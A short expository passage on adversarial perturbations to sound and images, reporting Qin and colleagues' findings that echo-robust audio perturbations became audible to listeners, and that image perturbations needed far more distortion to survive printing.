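Perturbations of both sound and images are also easier to notice if they have to survive a change of conditions. Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations never produced their targets once a simulator had added room echoes. Versions designed to withstand the echoes succeeded on 63 per cent of recordings, but every listener heard noise in them. With the masking penalty added, 83 per cent of listeners heard noise, and the success rate fell to about 50 per cent. For images, Qin and colleagues cite work in which perturbations needed more than 16 times as much distortion to survive being printed and photographed. A larger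 perturbation that survives such changes is better evidence of a stable sensitivity in the network than the smallest one that works.
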